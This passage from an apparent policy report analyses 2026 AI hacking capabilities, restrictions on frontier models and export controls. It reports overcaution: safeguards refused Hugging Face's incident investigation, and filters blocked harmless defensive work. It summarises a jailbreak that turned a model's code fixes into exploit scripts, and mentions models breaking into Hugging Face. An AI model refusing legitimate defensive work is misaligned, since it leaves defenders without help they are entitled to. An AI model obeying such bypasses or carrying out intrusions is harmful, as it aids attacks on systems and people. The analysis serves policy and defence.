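GLM-5.3 is some evidence that copying isn't the main explanation. Z.ai would have found Mythos Preview hard to copy because access to it was restricted, yet GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable exploit skill, appeared within about five months. This doesn't rule out copying, because Z.ai could have learned from other closed models in the meantime, including GPT-5.5. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the progress copying explains.

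Restricting a model delays attackers for longer if open-weight developers depend on closed models' answers, because the restriction slows those developers too. If they depend mainly on their own training, they will catch up at about the same speed whether or not the leading model is on sale. Researchers could test this by comparing how long open-weight models take to match restricted closed models with how long they take to match publicly available ones.

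### Can repetition replace a better model?

An attacker may not have to wait for an equal model if a weaker one is cheap enough to run many times. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Twelve attempts would raise K3's chance of success to 72%, about the same as the best closed model's in a single attempt. Twelve attempts would cost about $550 at GLM-5.2's estimated price of $46 per run, or $14 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price. Those models may succeed less often than K3, so these costs are only a rough guide, but a few hundred dollars is little to a criminal who expects a large ransom.

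Repeated attempts don't help if the chance of success is zero. K3 produced no full exploits for the 41 flaws, but that doesn't prove its chance was zero, since a model with a 7% chance on each flaw would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. Still, some of the exploits may well need an idea that K3 would never generate.

Retrying also helps less when failures share a cause. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into half of all networks and no chance against the other half, because they use a product it can't handle. Its average success rate is still 10%, but at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen network would succeed only 45% of the time, and more attempts could not raise this above 50%. K3's ten runs were all on the same network, so they can't show how often this happens.

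Real defenders may also notice the failures. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds with probability:

p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If defenders catch 30% of failed attempts, a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts gets in before being caught 27% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. A model with a 70% success rate gets in 89% of the time. Good monitoring therefore makes the better model more valuable to an attacker with a single target. That advantage matters less to a criminal who can move on to another victim or who is only searching downloaded code.

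### Whom does withholding delay?

A restriction can also delay defenders, as the June 2026 export order did when it cut off organisations in allied countries. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, presents a mathematical model of this trade-off. It compares four policies: keeping a model under its developer's control, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing them immediately with safeguards, and publishing them immediately with hardly any. Each policy's welfare is:

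welfare = discounted sum over time of (benefits − harm) − irreversible losses

Discounting gives later years less weight. Harm rises with the amount of opportunistic misuse and with how far attackers' abilities exceed defenders'. The benefits include privacy and competition. The irreversible losses arise mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated attackers, such as states, can steal a restricted model, copy it or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, often can't. Opportunists attack only if it is easy. If a group acquires substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, then after t years the expected gain to that group from having released the model is:

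gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. With Commey's illustrative rates and equal usefulness, the gains after one year are:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share of the full benefit that release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders without access | 1.43 years | 50% |
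| Opportunists | no realistic route | almost 100% |

In this example, withholding the model deprives defenders of more ability than it does sophisticated attackers, and it delays opportunists most. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restriction doesn't reduce that state's ability, so it has to be justified by the misuse it prevents by everyone else.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities. The share for continued control rose to 32.3% when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% with a narrower range. Continued control did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

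The most doubtful assumption in Commey's model is that attackers and defenders acquire substitutes independently. In 2026 both groups could get the main substitute, a new open-weight model, on the same day. Attackers could then get access sooner only through theft, stolen accounts or their own models. Commey also considers what happens if one group is slower to put a published model to use. In that case, immediate publication with safeguards beat the head start only if defenders were faster.

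### What defenders have to do with the time

AISI's argument for measuring the lag is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Commey points out that the length of the delay matters less than whether defenders finish first. If the developer never publishes the model, and both sides' times follow the same kind of random distribution, the formula for the chance that they do simplifies to:

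chance that defenders finish first = a ÷ (a + d)

Here a is the attackers' average wait for an equivalent model, and d is the average time defenders take to put protection in place. If attackers wait six months on average, defenders who need an average of one month finish first 86% of the time, and those who need a year finish first 33% of the time. Open-weight releases are more regular than the formula assumes, but on any reasonable assumptions an organisation that takes a year to install fixes would gain little from a delay of four to seven months.

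Defenders need time to find a flaw, write and test a fix, and get everyone to install it. AI has mostly sped up the first step. Fasano and colleagues say that the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached attackers. That figure doesn't measure how many were fixed in time, and maintainers had fixed very few when Anthropic announced the model.

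Fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox started from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Ament and colleagues, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, and the fastest took 12 hours. Setting up the experiments cost far more, and the attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Firefox already delivers updates every week, but Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster, so preparing includes changing how software makers publish fixes.

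Even when a fix is released promptly, thousands of separate organisations still have to install it. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Defenders had therefore found the flaws first, but word of them leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, though nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Site operators had days to act,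 so a head start of several months in finding the flaws would have helped only if someone had used it to prepare for rapid installation.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, doubts that delaying Mythos Preview prevented a disaster. He argued, in a passage quoted in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed more than a month later. He concluded that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have accelerated existing risks without causing a catastrophe. After October's run of critical flaws, he largely stood by this but said he was nervous. He also pointed out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

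The absence of a disaster is hard to interpret because we would also expect it if the delay had worked. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, some of the flaws that an attacker could have found with Mythos in April had been fixed. Attackers may also need more than a month to build a new model into their operations. To estimate how much the delay helped, investigators could list the flaws that attackers have exploited with open-weight models since August and check how many similar ones Glasswing's partners had already fixed.

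## What happened when particular models were restricted?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their models' strongest cyber abilities, and Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. The US government intervened that month with an order to Anthropic, followed two weeks later by a request to OpenAI.

### Developers' own limits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that hacking abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, so defenders needed to repair their software first. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to everyone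 once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close in August. Anthropic also wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards. It had not yet built them, and knew of no other developer that had.

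OpenAI admitted more people and varied what the model would do for them. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, it verifies who a user is and then relaxes the filters on GPT-5.5 for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The filters still block requests for help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network and attacking other people's systems. In May OpenAI reserved the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. From June, OpenAI said, individuals using its most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, which an attacker could use to steal a vetted user's account.

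In October Anthropic adopted a similar system, with three tiers that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
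| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. The US government helps review applications for the top tier.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off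 for everyone.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to control chip sales to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds for the controls. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In his letter, Lutnick warned of misuse by those services, according to a Reuters report described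 in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting someone use cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

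The apparent trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive had alarmed the administration. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to.

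On 26 June Lutnick allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research.

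When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration exploit that had caused the alarm. A user may therefore still get the answer from Opus 4.8, unless its safeguards prevent it.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. Classified tests of hacking ability would determine which models counted as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Executive Order 14409 explicitly does not authorise the government to require licences for AI models.

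The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that they intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

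On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff it was "not our preferred long term model". The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new series (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The attack started in OpenAI's own test environment, so no limit on which customers could use the model would have prevented it.

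According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the government finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that in October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

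The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Kessler gave that view some support when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the voluntary path. In October the White House and leading AI companies also released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

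### Were Fable 5's abilities unique?

Anthropic had shown the unpublished jailbreak research to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped to create the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. In her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and used several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

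Moussouris argued that these were ordinary defensive requests. A programmer who repairs a flaw needs to know what was wrong and whether the repair works, and the simplest way to check is often to try the attack again. She concluded that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. The new classifier blocks the reported technique, contrary to her claim that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, but it also raises more false alarms, which partly supports her conclusion.

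On 15 June dozens of security experts published an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised the letter, which eventually had nearly 150 signatures. The signatories wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also wrote that other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi, could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris, who also signed, said the other signatories had not read the research.

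In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had written a demonstration exploit in only one case, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could write it too, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests cheaply.

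The broader claim, that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good, is harder to defend. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model, and Mythos 5 later solved almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.5. The signatories were right that the demonstration showed nothing special, but it used simple flaws that a weak model could handle, so it provides little evidence of what an attacker could do with Fable 5 if its safeguards failed completely.

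Anthropic argued that this jailbreak could not have led that far. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and others have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. The Amazon technique would score near zero on the first criterion, which is close to uplift over the next best means, because Haiku 4.5 could do the same.

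### The case for restriction

The government explained little of its reasoning in public, but what others disclosed makes a reasonable case for a pause. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered better than those of nearly all human experts. A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had good enough safeguards. It doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before release, but still expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. When officials learned of a bypass within days of the launch, they had reason to fear that foreign intelligence services could find one too, perhaps a worse one.

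Officials also had to act before they knew how serious the bypass was. Pausing a model during an investigation makes sense if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the bypass leads to something serious, L is the harm attackers would do before investigators found out, and C is the harm done by the pause. If L is large enough, even a small p can justify a pause. The tests on weaker models are evidence that p was low, but Anthropic needed time to review the report and run those tests, and the government had reason to want its own check. A few days' investigation would have been easier to defend on these grounds than 18 days, especially since Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

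A developer can pause a model only if it controls the service. Anthropic could switch off both models at once, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 from the people who have downloaded it. Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, so that it could investigate jailbreaks and cut off the people who used them. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can still limit the damage, although an attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written.

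Many critics accepted that governments may sometimes need to block a model, and objected mainly to how the administration had done it. Anthropic supports this power if the law sets out a fair and transparent process. Senator Mark Warner also thought restrictions might sometimes be warranted, but he noted the administration's hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns had driven the decision. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials cared about hacking ability itself, though they treated OpenAI more leniently, with a request and a limited launch rather than the order and shutdown that Anthropic faced.

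### Wide access with monitoring

Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that because developers control their closed services, they should offer their best cyber abilities widely, watch for abuse and respond quickly. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. He adds that defenders are losing at present, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI fast, while a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation without it.

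Saxe also thinks restriction cannot work for long. Open-weight models are only months behind, attackers can remove their safeguards and train them further, and stopping their spread would take more cooperation between the United States and China than he considers realistic. He wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he is more worried about Chinese models running commands on most servers in democracies.

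The weakest part of Saxe's argument is his claim that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developers would catch them. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies relied on closed models, and their safeguards never stopped him for long. If monitoring works no better than that, wide access would also give such people a better tool. Saxe's point about skilled teams doesn't apply to this hacker either, since he probably could not have done the same without a model.

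Having more people and computing power helps defenders find flaws, but does less to get the fixes installed. Saxe knows this, and wants the security community to concentrate on exposed login pages, missing second login checks and out-of-date software. Fixing these problems doesn't require a frontier model, though a good agent could do much of the work. He and the supporters of tiered access therefore agree on a monitored, closed service for the strongest models, but differ on how much users should have to prove to get access.

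### What restrictions cost defenders

The best-documented drawback of restricting models comes from Hugging Face. Its security team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the July break-in from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

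The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). So the refusals did not prevent the investigation, though the company does not say how long they delayed it. Running the model in-house also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company, which may be reason enough to do it next time. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have their own capable model ready before an attack.

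Vetted access might also have helped, since it is meant to allow this kind of analysis. But even Anthropic's lowest tier has a two-day target for decisions, so a company has to apply before it needs access, which criminals using a downloaded model don't have to do. Independent researchers can't get the tier for exploit development, because only organisations can apply for it. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credentials has to supply, among other things, proof that it has been registered for a year and has at least two certified testers.

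Wrongly blocked requests are a smaller problem, but they affect many more people. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. On launch day, security workers joked online that the model would not do basic defensive tasks. Because nearly all users are harmless, even a fairly accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter blocks all of those but also 5% of the rest. It would then block about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one.

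Nobody has measured what defenders lost during the 18 days without Fable 5. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had written that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them. A few weeks without the best tool for finding flaws may therefore have delayed few repairs, although partners also used Mythos Preview to write fixes. Partners outside the United States waited longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over their access to Mythos 5.

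Stamos feared more lasting harm, telling Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Other experts warned that developers might remove useful abilities to avoid punishment. That has not happened so far. In August Anthropic widened defenders' access to Mythos 5's cyber abilities and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In November OpenAI gave approved defenders access to its specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

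### Did any restriction stop an attacker?

Nobody has publicly shown that one of these restrictions prevented or slowed a particular attack. The June order could hardly have produced such evidence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. That was too short a time for attackers to build it into their operations, so removing it would not have caused a visible drop in attacks. The government has not described any attempt by a foreign intelligence service to use Fable 5, or published what its agencies learned during the 13 days when only selected companies had GPT-5.6.

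Critics have no better evidence that restrictions fail. Moussouris wrote that the order did "nothing to impede attackers", but she gave no data on what attackers had been doing. She argued that other models could do the same work, or soon would be able to. That was true of the work in the Amazon report, but less so of the hardest exploits in June.

Anthropic found no case of anyone using its Fable and Mythos models for malicious hacking up to August. The restrictions may have worked, but attackers may also have been satisfied with cheaper models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Even if there was no misuse, the finding doesn't show which measure was responsible, since Mythos 5 had a short list of users, Fable 5 had strong filters, and Anthropic monitored both.

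Anthropic's bans on accounts used for malicious cyber activity are firmer evidence that a developer can act against attackers. But a banned user may just open a new account or switch to an open-weight model. Developers could learn more by checking how many banned users came back and how quickly, though they couldn't track those who switched to open-weight models.

The clearest case of a restriction frustrating an attacker is that of the Russian-speaking criminal who failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model. He was already attacking AI companies with other tools, so it is impossible to say how much more harm he would have done with that model.

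## Could people, data and tools be controlled instead?

Governments tried to limit the spread of hacking skill long before anyone restricted an AI model. They put export controls on attack tools and prosecuted former intelligence staff who hacked for foreign governments. Some analysts now want to control training data too. Such controls can work only if officials can find what they want to control and stop attackers from getting it elsewhere. Even then, a control does more harm than good if it restricts something defenders need more than attackers do.

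### Export controls on attack tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States but not China, on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country applies the list through its own laws. In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

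The members controlled the platforms that deliver and direct intrusion software, the know-how behind those platforms, and the know-how for developing intrusion software, according to *Information Security Controls* (2021), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. They did not control intrusion software itself, including exploits.

The control on know-how for developing intrusion software also covered defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product normally explains to the company how an attacker could exploit it. That explanation is itself such know-how, so the researcher might have needed an export licence to report the bug. When the Commerce Department proposed adopting the controls in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, and many commenters warned that this control could cripple legitimate research.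 Katie Moussouris, who later joined the American experts renegotiating the text, writes on Luta Security's website that the wording threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders".

The department dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt know-how that people exchange to get a flaw fixed or to respond to a break-in. They also exempted ordinary update software and narrowed the description of the platforms. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. Two months later the department closed a potential loophole for tools that contain encryption, according to *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022).

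The resulting US rule is narrow. It does not cover anything already published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* explain that it does not cover unpublished exploits either, but does cover unpublished know-how for writing them, unless the purpose is to fix a flaw or respond to an incident. Exporters can send the controlled tools to most countries without a licence. They need one for government customers in a long list of countries, and for many private customers in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. They always need one if they have reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into systems without the owner's consent.

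The bureau expected the new rule to cause little disruption. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments, worth $39 million, in the related categories that it already tracked. Only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, would have needed a licence application under the rule.

This rule might stop an American company from selling an attack platform to a hostile ministry, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading Metasploit. It also doesn't cover services, and the bureau says that running a testing tool remotely from an American server is not an export.

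The rule covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software, so it could apply to some AI tools. A private scaffold that experts built to write exploits might qualify, but a general-purpose model probably would not. A model with extra training in exploit writing is harder to classify. The bureau wrote its guidance in early 2022, before exploit-writing scaffolds of this kind existed.

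### Former intelligence staff

The State Department's arms-export rules cover services, so they can apply to someone who takes only their knowledge abroad. The best-known case is Project Raven, which two former Justice Department lawyers describe in detail in *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021).

The United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help build its own version of the US National Security Agency. CyberPoint staffed the project with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives, under a State Department licence that forbade it to target Americans. The operatives first hacked members of Islamic State, but their targets grew to include journalists and human rights activists. In late 2015 DarkMatter, an Emirati company, took over. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke stayed on without a new licence, although CyberPoint had told them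 they needed one. They arranged for DarkMatter to buy phone exploits from two American companies and supervised the use of those exploits.

In September 2021 the Justice Department charged the three men, treating hacking as a violation of the arms-export rules for the first time. It agreed to drop the charges after three years if they met terms that, SecurityWeek reported, included paying $1.68 million and cutting ties with Emirati intelligence. Van Grack and Folio attribute the leniency to the case's unusual facts. Because the men had done similar work under a licence, prosecutors would have struggled to prove they knew it had become illegal. Many of their colleagues had also done the same work. Van Grack and Folio expected harsher treatment in future cases, and noted that a senior official had spoken of policing the transfer of "human knowledge".

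A House committee approved a bill that month to bar former intelligence staff from certain foreign jobs for 30 months, and Congress enacted such a ban in 2022. Much of a person's secret knowledge of particular flaws will go out of date in 30 months, but their general skill will last much longer.

The ban would not have applied to Peter Williams, an Australian. He worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He later ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (Department of Justice, *Former General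 Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*), and the US Treasury sanctioned the broker the same day (CyberScoop).

Williams was convicted of stealing trade secrets, so the case depended more on the exploits being company property than on any rule about hacking knowledge. His contracts with the broker promised him further payments for follow-on support, evidently because the broker thought the exploits were worth more with someone available to keep them working. A model that can repair exploits might now do some of that work, which would make controls on people less effective.

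In both cases the authorities acted years after the first offence. Heavy sentences may deter others, but they can't recover an exploit that a foreign government already has. These laws also cover only a small part of the expertise that could go into an AI model. The people who built TU Wien's practice machines and the DoGNAVY-Exploit scaffold worked mainly at universities and research groups. Limits on former intelligence staff don't apply to someone who learned to hack there.

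### China's rules on reporting flaws

The American rule exempts bug reports so that software makers can fix their products. China also wants flaws fixed, but it makes sure the state learns about them early. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also encourage independent researchers to report flaws, and forbid them to share unpublished ones with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

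The ministry has leverage over the companies involved. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after the company failed to promptly tell it about a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software that an Alibaba engineer had reported to the software's American maintainers.

Early reports also give the state a chance to exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. Outsiders can't confirm this, because they rarely know how a state learned of a particular flaw. But the rules show that a government can collect the results of hacking skill without limiting who acquires it. They also leave some foreign defenders worse off, since a researcher in China can't warn a foreign company that uses the faulty product but didn't make it.

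### Training data

Much of the data for teaching a model to hack is already public. Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, for example, drew on public puzzles or write-ups. Deleting such material from the internet is not realistic, and it would hurt the students and defenders who learn from it. Contractors, brokers and intelligence agencies, however, keep unpublished exploits secret for their own reasons. Laws against theft already protect these exploits, and Williams was prosecuted under them.

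Commercial training data is somewhere in between. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) points out that American policymakers have focused on chips and ignored companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which build specialised data for AI developers. Dagher argues that American firms sell this data to Chinese laboratories, and that the government could use existing law to stop them.

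A few large companies that sign contracts and send invoices are much easier to find than individual hackers. But a developer that loses a supplier can hire people to build the same thing. TU Wien's team wrote software that generated practice machines, and language models can now help write such software. A ban might therefore delay a large developer, but it probably would not stop a small team that wants a model for one narrow kind of attack.

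Officials would also have to decide which data counts as hacking data. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's skill came from general improvements in code and reasoning, a ban on data about exploits would miss the most important source. A ban on all advanced programming data would cover that source, but it would be an attempt to slow China's whole AI industry, and officials should weigh its drawbacks on that basis.

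Export controls may already cover some datasets. *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a JD Supra article about military AI, warns that a dataset derived from controlled defence systems may itself be technical data, which companies can't export without permission. By the same logic, trajectories that record how a contractor developed a military exploit could be technical data, while a record of someone solving a public puzzle would not be.

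### Copying a closed model's answers

A closed model's answers are another kind of training data, and its developer can see who requests them. In July 2026, amid accusations that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 this way, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies whose copying amounted to theft, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. (American companies need a licence to export to anyone on the Entity List.) Moonshot denied the accusation and attributed K3's performance to its design. Several researchers also doubted that Fable 5 had been public long enough before K3 was finished for Moonshot to have trained K3 on its answers.

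Copying is harder to detect when the copier wants only a narrow skill. TU Wien's small model was trained to imitate 2,000 attempts by its teacher. If each attempt took 20 requests, a copier would need 40,000, and could spread them across a few dozen accounts without standing out on a large service. Copying a frontier model's abilities more broadly would take far more requests, so the developer would be more likely to notice. Limits on copying are therefore more promising against a company building a rival model than against a criminal gang training a narrow one. The gang may also be able to use an open-weight teacher.

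### Where export controls could affect open-weight models

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the decision to publish model weights and the supply of computing power.

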